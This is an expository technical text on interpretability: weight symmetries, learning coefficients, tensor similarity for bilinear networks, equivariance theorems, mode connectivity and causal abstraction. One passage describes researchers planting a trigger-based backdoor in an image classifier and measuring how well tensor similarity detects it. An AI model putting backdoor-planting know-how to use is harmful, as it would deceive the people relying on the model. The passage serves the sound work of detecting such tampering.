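An attention head has extra freedom if the products of its weight matrices have less than full rank. For example, when a column of $W_Q$ is zero, the matching column of $W_K$ has no effect and can take any value. Varadarajan and colleagues analyse this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter values give the same predictions. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a given solution, the volume of weights whose error is below $\varepsilon$ shrinks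 roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so a low $\lambda$ means many nearby weights do almost equally well. For an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters.

They study a graph-attention model in which only the query and key matrices learn, with a second model of the same design supplying the correct answers. For a full-rank head they derive

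$$\lambda = \frac{2d\,d_h - d_h^2}{2},$$

which is half the number of weights left after subtracting the dimensions of the symmetry. A head the size of GPT-2 Small's would have 98,304 query and key weights and a coefficient of 47,104. Permutations don't lower $\lambda$, because they produce separate copies of a solution and no flat directions around it.

If the correct product has a lower rank $r$ and the learning head represents it in the balanced form, only $r(2d-r)$ directions change the product to first order. With $r = 32$, half the full rank of a GPT-2 head, that is 48,128 of the 98,304 directions. The others change the product only at second order or not at all. The derivation assumes that the inputs vary enough for every change in the product to affect the attention weights, and Varadarajan and colleagues stress that this must be checked for the data at hand.

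Real training data may well violate that assumption, because a change to the weights can alter the function without altering the output on any training input. For example, if two input coordinates were always equal during training, a neuron that reads the first and a neuron that reads the second would behave identically on all the training data, although they compute different functions. Zhao and colleagues include such cases by using a looser definition of symmetry, which requires the output to stay the same only on some of the data.

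*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq et al., 2024) proposes removing this freedom in the weights before interpreting a network, and lists three sources of it. First, a layer's activations may be linearly dependent over the training data, so some combinations of the next layer's weights have no effect on that data. Second, the gradients that flow back to a layer may be linearly dependent, so changing the layer's output in some directions does not affect the network's output, at least when the changes are small. Third, several ReLU neurons may switch on for exactly the same inputs. They act as a linear layer on those inputs, and their weights can be mixed as long as the mixed neurons still switch on together.

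Moving the weights along any of these directions at most preserves behaviour on the training data. In the example of the equal coordinates, the two neurons give different outputs on any input where those coordinates differ.

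## Comparing polynomial networks through their weight tensors

We can check whether two polynomials are the same function by expanding both and comparing coefficients. For example, $(x+1)^2-1$ and $x(x+2)$ both expand to $x^2+2x$. A neural network that only adds and multiplies computes polynomials of its inputs, so we can compare two such networks the same way, without matching up neurons or choosing test inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a score called tensor similarity. They want a score that needs no dataset, is unaffected by weight symmetries and takes little compute even for large networks, and they doubt that ordinary architectures allow one.

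### Bilinear layers and bilinear attention

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity, so it multiplies two linear functions of the input. With $x$ as a column and an extra 1 on top, $\tilde x = (1, x)$, the layer computes

$$f(x) = D\big((L\tilde x)\odot(R\tilde x)\big),$$

where $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Written out, output $k$ is

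$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i,j} A_{kij}\,\tilde x_i\,\tilde x_j, \qquad A_{kij} = \sum_h D_{kh}L_{hi}R_{hj}.$$

$A$ is a tensor, a table of numbers with any number of indices. $A$ has one index for the output and two for the input. The sum over $h$ runs over all hidden neurons, so reordering or rescaling them doesn't change $A$.

Attention needs a similar change because softmax is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention multiplies two sets of raw attention scores entry by entry instead:

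$$\Big[\big(XW_{Q_1}W_{K_1}^{\top}X^{\top}\big)\odot\big(XW_{Q_2}W_{K_2}^{\top}X^{\top}\big)\Big]\,XW_VW_O.$$

The token table $X$ appears five times, so each output is a polynomial of degree 5.

### Symmetrisation and the guarantee

The tensor $A$ still depends on an arbitrary choice, the order of the two factors. Take the function $x_1x_2$ and leave out the constant 1. If $L$ reads $x_1$ and $R$ reads $x_2$, the tensor is $e_1\otimes e_2$. If they swap roles, it is $e_2\otimes e_1$:

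$$e_1\otimes e_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_2\otimes e_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of matching entries. Here it is 0, as if the two layers had nothing in common. Symmetrisation replaces a tensor by its average over all orderings of the input indices, which turns both matrices into

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

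The cosine between them is then 1.

Symmetrisation never changes the function, because the part it removes multiplies $x_1x_2$ by some number and $x_2x_1$ by minus that number, and these terms cancel. No other redundancy remains, because symmetric tensors with $n$ input indices correspond one to one with homogeneous polynomials of degree $n$, whose terms each multiply exactly $n$ variables. This result is called polarisation. The extra 1 in $\tilde x$ extends it to polynomials with lower-degree terms, since $3x_1$ can be written as $3\cdot 1\cdot x_1$. The symmetrised tensor of a single layer is therefore a canonical form of the layer's function. Unlike sorted neurons or singular vectors, it changes only slightly when the weights change slightly.

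Tensor similarity is the cosine between two symmetrised tensors,

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert},$$

and lies between −1 and 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a cosine equals 1 exactly when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. Combined with polarisation, this gives the paper's central guarantee: the similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. That is slightly looser than functional equivalence. Doubling all of a classifier's output scores leaves its similarity with the original at 1, and it still picks the same class, but its probabilities after softmax become more extreme.

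### What a score below 1 means

The plain cosine is hard to interpret below 1. It gives $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ a similarity of 0, although neither function is ever negative and their outputs tend to agree in sign. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore weight the tensor entries so that the inner product equals the average product of the two outputs over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. They call this weighting the Gaussian metric. For a single output of a bilinear layer without the constant, with symmetrised matrices $A$ and $B$, it gives

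$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)] = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB) + \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. For $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ this is 1, and for either function with itself it is 3, so their similarity is 1/3. Higher degrees require a sum over all ways of pairing the indices of the two tensors, but no sampling of inputs.

For single layers, the guarantee holds with either weighting, so both versions give a score of 1 to the same pairs and differ only in scores below 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless describe the Gaussian version as a stricter equivalence.

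### Deep networks without the full tensor

Three bilinear layers in a row compute polynomials of degree 8. With 128 inputs and no constant, the full tensor would have $128^8$ entries for each output, or about 70 quadrillion. The inner product can still be computed one layer at a time. At each layer, the method stores a table $G$ that holds the inner product between every unit of network $A$ and every unit of network $B$, with each unit treated as a polynomial of the original input. $G$ starts as the identity matrix, because both networks have the same input coordinates. A bilinear layer updates it to

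$$D_A\Big[(L_AGL_B^{\top})\odot(R_AGR_B^{\top}) + (L_AGR_B^{\top})\odot(R_AGL_B^{\top})\Big]D_B^{\top}.$$

The two terms in the brackets cover the two orderings of the factors. The trace of the last table is the inner product of the networks, up to a constant that cancels in the similarity.

This recursion symmetrises each layer separately. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not symmetrise over all the input indices at once, because that would break up the layered structure and make the computation intractable. Two deep networks that compute the same function can therefore have a low similarity. For example, one network can compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ by squaring each input in its first layer and multiplying the squares in its second, while another multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first and then squares the product. Both $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have inner product 0 with $x_1x_2$, so $G$ is 0 after the first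 layer and the similarity is 0.

For deep networks, then, a score of 1 proves that the functions are proportional, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare only networks of the same design, but this doesn't solve the problem, since both networks in the example consist of two bilinear layers. An exact average over Gaussian inputs would give the two networks a score of 1, but the recursion above leaves out the pairings within each network that this average requires.

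### Four experiments

Three of the four experiments use a single bilinear layer, so this problem does not arise. The first trained a classifier on greyscale photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Training started with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit per stage, up to 9. Of three further stages, the first kept all ten digits as a control, the second removed the 9 and the third brought it back. Tensor similarity between checkpoints clearly separated the stages with a 9 from those without, while CKA on the outputs and the cosine between weight matrices showed much weaker patterns. Each output has its own slice of the tensor, which can be compared separately. After the 9 was removed, its slice resembled those from before the network had learned the digit and was nearly orthogonal to those from stages that included it.

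A variant of this experiment compared models with different random seeds. The researchers took a second model's tensor from after it had learned the 9 and subtracted its tensor from before. The difference is also a tensor, so they could measure the first model's similarity to it. This similarity fell when they removed the 9 from the first model's training and recovered when they restored it. This result is more relevant to universality than the main comparisons in all four experiments, which are between checkpoints of one training run.

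The second experiment trained a bilinear layer on addition modulo 113, with 60% of the 12,769 possible sums as training data. Accuracy on the unseen sums jumped from chance to perfect, as is typical of grokking. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial weights, memorisation and the final solution. The function kept changing after the jump in accuracy. Networks usually solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, and here the frequencies settled only near the end of training. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore have placed the final solution too early.

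In the third experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that a trigger activates. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the SVHN training images and labelled them all as 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%. They summarised each score as the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average between checkpoints on opposite sides.

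| What they compared | Gap between before and after |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Weight matrices, by cosine | 0.15 |
| Weight tensors | 0.24 |
| Weight tensors, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Outputs on triggered images give the largest gap, but that test requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity does best among the methods that don't require the trigger, although its lead over the simple cosine between weight matrices is modest. It also requires an earlier, clean checkpoint for comparison. Ordinary further training changes the function too, so a developer can infer from a drop in similarity that something changed, but not that the change is a backdoor.

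The last experiment used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Tensor similarity divided its 101 checkpoints into several periods with sharp transitions between them, whereas existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not identify what the model learned at each transition. Because the model has two layers, some of the drops in similarity may also reflect a different way of building similar polynomials.

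### Gaussian inputs and real inputs

Tensor similarity does not depend on data, so it counts differences between networks on inputs that never occur. It averages over Gaussian inputs, which are random mixtures of tokens, but a language model receives only whole tokens.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small task, finding the position of the second-highest of four numbers. They trained single bilinear layers on nine input distributions, with five seeds each, and compared tensor similarity with output similarity. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10 and so almost never the answer. With that distribution, many weights had no effect on the result but still contributed to the tensor.

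The eight high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A bilinear layer without constants gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so accuracy did not rise above about 50% on the six distributions symmetric around zero. Real data also seems closer to the exception, since images and text occupy a small part of the input space. Replacing the Gaussian average with an average over real data would make the score depend on a dataset again.

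### How well polynomial networks perform

Tensor similarity does not apply to standard transformers, because softmax and the usual MLP nonlinearities are not polynomials. Its practical value therefore depends partly on whether bilinear models can compete with standard transformers.

There is good evidence that bilinear MLPs perform well. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained models to fill in missing text, keeping parameter counts and computation equal. The bilinear version reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.648, better than 1.677 for ReLU but worse than 1.633 for the best gated version. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) still considered it an open question whether this result would hold at larger scales.

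In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, the gated MLP in many current models. In a model of about 30 million parameters, SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss, but the two reached practically the same loss in the same training time. They also converted the MLPs of TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers by gradually removing the nonlinearity during 400 million tokens of further training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training. The converted model still has softmax attention, so tensor similarity cannot compare it as a whole.

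There is less evidence for fully bilinear transformers. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters and found that making both the MLPs and the attention bilinear required about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Nearly all of the extra data was needed because of the change to attention. Riggs, who also co-authored the tensor similarity paper, puts the true difference anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, because bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters and the comparison treated both kinds of attention as equally fast. The bilinear models did much worse at the size of GPT-2 Small, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for softmax attention. These models were also not entirely polynomial, because they normalised their queries and keys.

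### Same function, different algorithm

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present tensor similarity as a way to verify that two sub-networks carry out the same internal logic. What the guarantee covers is the function. A bilinear layer can compute $x_1x_2$ with one hidden neuron that multiplies the inputs, or with two that square their sum and their difference:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

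Both layers have the same symmetrised tensor, so their similarity is 1. Yet they compute different intermediate values and respond differently to ablation. Removing the only neuron of the first layer leaves 0, while removing the second neuron of the other layer leaves $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$.

Breaking the tensor into simpler pieces does not recover the difference. The symmetrised matrix for one output can be split into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so that, without the constant, the output is

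$$f(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)^2.$$

For $x_1x_2$, the eigendecomposition always produces the formula with two squares, even if the layer multiplies the inputs directly. The eigenvectors are still useful for comparing functions across seeds. Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits five times at each of several sizes, and the most important eigenvector for a digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. Keeping only a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Independently trained layers thus relied on similar image patterns, at least on this easy task.

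As a next step towards comparing mechanisms, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose applying tensor similarity to parts of a network, such as single paths through a deep bilinear transformer. Matching functions at every intermediate stage would be much better evidence that two networks share an algorithm than matching input-output behaviour. But a researcher would have to decide which parts correspond. A part that begins or ends in a hidden layer also depends on that layer's coordinates, which separately trained networks do not share, so the networks would again need to be aligned. Paths from input tokens to output scores avoid the coordinate problem. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that their experiments cover detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to the components responsible.

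## Input transformations and the symmetry of internal layers

A weight symmetry changes a network's weights and leaves its output alone. Networks can also have symmetries in their inputs. If we mirror a photograph of a cat from left to right, a good classifier still answers "cat", so it is invariant to mirroring. A network that draws the cat's outline should be equivariant instead, meaning that its output changes in step with the input, because a mirrored photograph needs a mirrored outline. For an input $x$ and a transformation $g$,

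$$f(g\cdot x) = f(x)\ \text{(invariance)}, \qquad f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)\ \text{(equivariance)}.$$

The transformation may act differently on outputs than on inputs, and invariance is the case in which it does nothing to the output.

Shifting a sequence is another example. Suppose a network subtracts from each number the one before it, so that 0, 3, 0, 0 becomes 0, 3, −3, 0. If we shift the input one place to the right, giving 0, 0, 3, 0, the output shifts too, giving 0, 0, 3, −3. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, are equivariant to shifts because they apply the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position.

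Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, point out that the meaning of "invariant" depends strongly on context. A network may be invariant for every possible input or only on the data it normally receives, and this affects what we can infer about its layers.

### Rotated copies of one circuit

Some equivariance develops during training rather than by design. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of near-identical detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. The model has ten curve detectors that differ mainly in orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of them, the others responded at the expected angles. Line detectors also come in rotated copies, circle detectors in several sizes and colour detectors in several hues. In the middle layers,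 rotated copies become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, become more common.

The weights between families match as well. If $T$ replaces each neuron by its transformed counterpart, then approximately

$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)},$$

where a rotation also turns the filter itself. For example, four early curve detectors at right angles to each other feed four later ones. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. Sixteen filters connect the two groups, but up to rotation only four of them differ, one for each angle between the two curves. Anyone who has worked out how one of the later detectors gets its input has therefore worked out all four. Olah and colleagues picked these eight neurons for their clean weights, so most circuits will not reduce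 as neatly.

*Curve Detectors*, a companion article, describes all ten curve detectors as variants of one algorithm. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built curve neurons by hand from the ideas they had extracted. These handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of orientations and radii.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the families took a lot of manual searching, that some families lack a member, and that a detector may be wired slightly differently from others in its family. As a test, they trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. The new network classified images very badly because they had not tuned it, but the match is still evidence that they identified the families correctly.

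### Symmetric functions with asymmetric layers

Suppose a network adds up two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2)$. Swapping the inputs swaps the neurons' values and leaves the output unchanged. For example, the input (1, 0) gives the hidden values (2, 1), and (0, 1) gives (1, 2). A network is layerwise equivariant if every hidden layer transforms in a corresponding way whenever the input does.

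A network can compute a symmetric function without having symmetric layers. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, give the example of a network with two hidden neurons. The first produces the network's output, $-2\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, and the second receives $2x_1+3x_2$ but has an outgoing weight of zero. Swapping the inputs changes the second neuron's value, and no other neuron takes on its old value. Setting the second neuron's incoming weights to zero makes both layers symmetric without changing the function.

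The second kind of exception comes from the data. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, consider images in which an important feature always occurs in several orientations at once. A network that detects only one of these orientations can give the right answer for both an image and its mirror image, so it is invariant on that data even though its layers are not symmetric.

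### The layerwise equivariance theorem

Shahverdi and colleagues prove that if a network is equivariant and identifiable, then each of its layers is equivariant too. A network is identifiable here if exactly one weight symmetry maps its weights to any other weights that compute the same function. For an MLP without biases, $f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x))$, where $x$ is a column vector, the argument goes as follows.

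1. Transform the input by $g$ and undo the change at the output. Because $f$ is equivariant, $g^{-1}f(gx) = f(x)$.
2. Absorb both operations into the weights. The first layer becomes $W_1g$ and the last becomes $g^{-1}W_L$, while the layers between them stay as they were. This gives a second set of weights for the same function.
3. By identifiability, the two sets differ by a weight symmetry. Each hidden layer $i$ therefore has a matrix $k_i$, such as a reordering of its neurons, with
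$$W_1g = k_1W_1, \qquad W_ik_{i-1} = k_iW_i, \qquad W_Lk_{L-1} = gW_L.$$
4. These equations mean that transforming the input by $g$ transforms the first hidden layer by $k_1$, the next by $k_2$, and so on until the output changes by $g$. Every layer is equivariant.
5. Since only one symmetry relates the two sets, the matrices for two transformations in a row are the products of the matrices for each. Mirroring an image twice restores it, so applying $k_i$ twice must restore the hidden layer. If $k_i$ is a reordering, it leaves each neuron in place or swaps it with a partner.

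When the matrices are reorderings, the middle equation is the rule that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, $W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$. The theorem does not fully explain their finding, because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, for which identifiability is unproven, and because a rotation by 36 degrees, the step between ten evenly spaced curve detectors, does not map the pixel grid onto itself.

The proof requires the network to be exactly equivariant on every input. The transformation must also act linearly on inputs and outputs so that the outer layers can absorb it. Mirroring an image is linear because it only rearranges pixels, but lengthening a dog's snout is not. The proof allows idle and duplicate neurons if removing them leaves a smaller identifiable network. The main open question is which networks are identifiable.

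| Network | Identifiability |
|---|---|
| Tanh MLP | proved, apart from idle and duplicate neurons |
| MLP with activation $z^m$, for $m$ large relative to the widths | proved, with the same exception |
| Deep ReLU MLP | partial results only |
| Deep attention, one head per layer, no softmax | proved |
| Deep attention with softmax | open |
| Networks with skip connections | outside the theorem |

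Bökman and Kahl prove a special case for ReLU networks. If a network has two layers with invertible weight matrices, its function can be equivariant only if ReLU is equivariant to the transformation of the hidden layer. ReLU commutes only with reorderings and positive rescalings, so the hidden layer must transform in one of these ways.

In an attention layer, whole heads take the place of neurons, so transforming the input should reorder the heads or change the basis of each head's output. Shahverdi and colleagues analyse attention without skip connections or layer normalisation, so their theorem does not yet apply to any standard language model.

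### Mirror symmetry in trained networks

Trained networks are only approximately equivariant. To see whether the predicted structure still appears, Shahverdi and colleagues trained four-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Some networks classified the images, and others were autoencoders, which reproduced them. During the second half of training, a penalty encouraged equivariance to mirroring. They then fitted a linear map to predict a layer's values on a mirrored input from its values on the original, and measured the relative error on new random inputs.

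| Network | Error after the first nonlinearity | Error after the second linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh autoencoder | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GELU autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Tanh classifier | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| GELU classifier | 0.19 | 0.064 |

The tanh networks fit the theorem well. Most of their first-layer filters are symmetric or have a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed, which tanh permits. The tanh classifier's first-layer error was 0.48 for upside-down images, which the penalty did not cover, so the low values are not simply due to a test that is easy to pass.

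GELU behaves differently because $\mathrm{GELU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z$. Two neurons with opposite weights can therefore pass a linear signal through the layer, and this signal can be equivariant without reordering neurons. The second linear layer performs the subtraction, which explains why the error falls there. In an autoencoder with eight attention heads, mirroring the image mirrored most heads' attention patterns and made two heads swap roles, but this is a single qualitative example.

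Bökman and Kahl tested larger convolutional networks by merging each one with its mirror image. They flipped every filter, reordered the channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) to match the original, averaged the two sets of weights and measured how much accuracy fell. Training is just as likely to produce the flipped network as the original, since flipped initial weights and flipped images would have led to it. If separately trained networks are the same up to reordering, as Entezari and colleagues conjectured, a network should therefore match its mirror image.

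Merging VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with their own mirror images lowered accuracy by 4.0% of its original value. Training with a penalty for different outputs on an image and its mirror image reduced this drop to 0.2%, close to the 0.1% for networks with mirror symmetry built in. Two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet lost 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points. Other researchers had reported a drop of 20 points from merging two separately trained ResNet50s, so these networks resemble their own mirror images much more than separately trained networks resemble each other. Four ResNet50s trained without labels lost 8–17% of their accuracy, although their training also encouraged invariance to mirroring. Their layers may be less symmetric, or the matching of channels may have failed, which Bökman and Kahl say happens occasionally.

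### Shared invariances as a definition of mechanism

Invariance can also be used to compare two networks. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) assumes that independent variables, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each image. An intervention changes one variable and keeps the rest fixed, for instance by moving a cow from a meadow to a beach. The paper calls a network invariant to an intervention if the intervention doesn't raise the network's average loss, and calls two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions from a given list.

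To produce dissimilar networks, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position gave away the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without it relied on the object. They then measured accuracy along paths between the weights of the two kinds of network. Every straight path crossed a barrier, even after they matched the neurons, but they found curved paths without one.

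*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* conjectures that if no low-loss straight path connects two trained networks after allowing for weight symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. The abstract presents this as a result, but the paper proves it only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. The converse is false, because networks connected by such a path can still use different mechanisms. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in training and the target is their common value. The linear models $x_1$ and $x_2$ both fit perfectly, as does every weighted average of them, yet they rely on different inputs.

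In a more practical test, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images with boxes and then fine-tuned it on clean images. At a low or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two and the network stopped relying on the box. The researchers then designed a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier and makes the network's representations of images with and without the box more similar. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of images.

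| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Different object, original box and label | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The barrier method almost completely removed the network's reliance on the box. This supports the conjecture only indirectly, because part of the method directly trains the network to ignore the box.

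### How much a barrier proves

Around the same time, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, similarly found that language models without a low-loss straight path between them generalised differently and relied on different attributes of the text. Barez and colleagues still describe the general claim as a conjecture in their 2026 survey.

Later work also clarified how much a barrier depends on training history. According to *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024), a low-loss straight line usually connects two networks that share roughly the first 10% of training and then train on the data in different orders. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) adds that networks without this shared start typically need their neurons permuted first. A barrier between two independently trained networks may therefore come from poorly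 aligned neurons rather than from different mechanisms.

Permuting neurons may not be enough either. In the model $f(x) = abx$, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) compute the same function, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) multiplies $x$ by about 1.56 instead of 1. Swapping the two weights in one of these solutions removes the barrier between them. For (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25), whose midpoint multiplies $x$ by 1.125, only rescaling removes it. Lubana and colleagues consider symmetries other than permutation unlikely to matter for networks trained in the usual way, but *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives new theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails.

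### Different algorithms with the same invariances

Even exact symmetry does not determine the algorithm. Both XOR procedures from the first section give the same answer when we swap $x$ and $y$, and both are symmetric at every step. But the swap leaves the first procedure's intermediate values, $x$ OR $y$ and $x$ AND $y$, unchanged, while it exchanges the second's, $x$ AND NOT $y$ and $y$ AND NOT $x$. Shahverdi and colleagues note that their theorem does not determine how a hidden layer will transform.

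Researchers could use this difference to compare networks. When mirroring an image reorders a layer's neurons, the number that stay in place and the number of swapped pairs are invariants, because they do not depend on how we list the neurons. If two layers differ in either number, no reordering can make them match, but equal numbers don't prove that the layers compute the same thing.

Mechanistic similarity as Lubana and colleagues define it depends only on outputs, so it cannot distinguish the two XOR procedures. It does distinguish a network that relies on the box from one that relies on the object, even when both classify the training images correctly. But if two networks both rely on an animal's shape, one using the outline of the head and the other the number of legs, they count as similar unless the list of interventions varies these features separately.

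## Causal abstraction as a definition of the same algorithm

The two XOR procedures have the same outputs and the same invariances, but intervening on an intermediate value distinguishes them. Causal abstraction bases its definition on this kind of test. A written-out algorithm counts as an interpretation of a network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

### Causal models and the commuting condition

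A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and apply the rules in order. To intervene on it, we replace a variable's rule with a fixed value and recompute everything that depends on it. We can treat an algorithm as a causal model whose variables are its intermediate results, and a neural network as one whose variables are its neurons. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop the theory as a foundation for interpretability and restate activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods in its terms.

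An abstraction needs two translations. One, $\tau$, turns a complete state of the network $L$ into a state of the algorithm $H$. The other, $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. Both orders must lead to the same state.

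*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where the network represents each variable of the algorithm. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction (2019) adds this information by giving each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a function that reads the variable's value from that group. Some neurons may belong to no group.

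Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a handwritten network that takes two pairs of objects and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. Two of its neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Their values are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they represent the variable "the first pair matches". Two more neurons do the same for the second pair.

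### Adding three numbers

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers in two steps, first $S = a+b$ and then $S+c$, and a network adds them with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.6(a+b) - 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8(a+b) + 0.6c, \qquad \text{output} = -0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2.$$

The output is always $a+b+c$, but neither neuron holds $a+b$ by itself.

An interchange intervention applies activation patching to both the algorithm and the network, replacing a value computed on a base input with the corresponding value from a source input. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 1), the algorithm's $S$ changes from 3 to 9, so its output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also return 12 when we patch the activations that correspond to $S$.

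| What we copy from the source run | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| First neuron | (4.6, 4.2) | 4.96 |
| Second neuron | (−0.6, 7.8) | 11.04 |
| The combination $0.6h_1+0.8h_2$ | (3, 9) | 12 |

The combination in the last row equals $a+b$. To replace it, we rotate the hidden layer into the coordinates $0.6h_1+0.8h_2$ and $-0.8h_1+0.6h_2$, swap the first coordinate, and rotate back. The second coordinate, which equals $c$, keeps its value from the base. The network passes this test for every pair of inputs, so it implements the algorithm.

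The network does not implement the algorithm that computes $T = b+c$ first and then $a+T$. On the same two inputs, that algorithm would return 1 + 6 = 7 after an interchange of $T$, or 2 + 6 = 8 if the base were (2, 1, 3). But the network has the same hidden activations for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), because it has merged $a$ and $b$, so no intervention on this layer could produce 7 for one and 8 for the other.

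Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how close a network comes to passing the test. It is the share of tested interventions after which the network's output equals the algorithm's output. IIA is 100% for $S$ and the rotated coordinate.

### Distributed alignment search

In the addition network we could read the right rotation off the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced for trained networks, learns it by gradient descent:

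1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables gets.
2. A rotation matrix, random at first, converts the layer's activations on a base and a source input into new coordinates.
3. The coordinates reserved for a variable take their values from the source, and the inverse rotation converts the mixture back into activations.
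4. The network finishes its run from there. The loss is high if its output differs from what the algorithm returns after the same interchange.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to lower the loss, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The final IIA comes from pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

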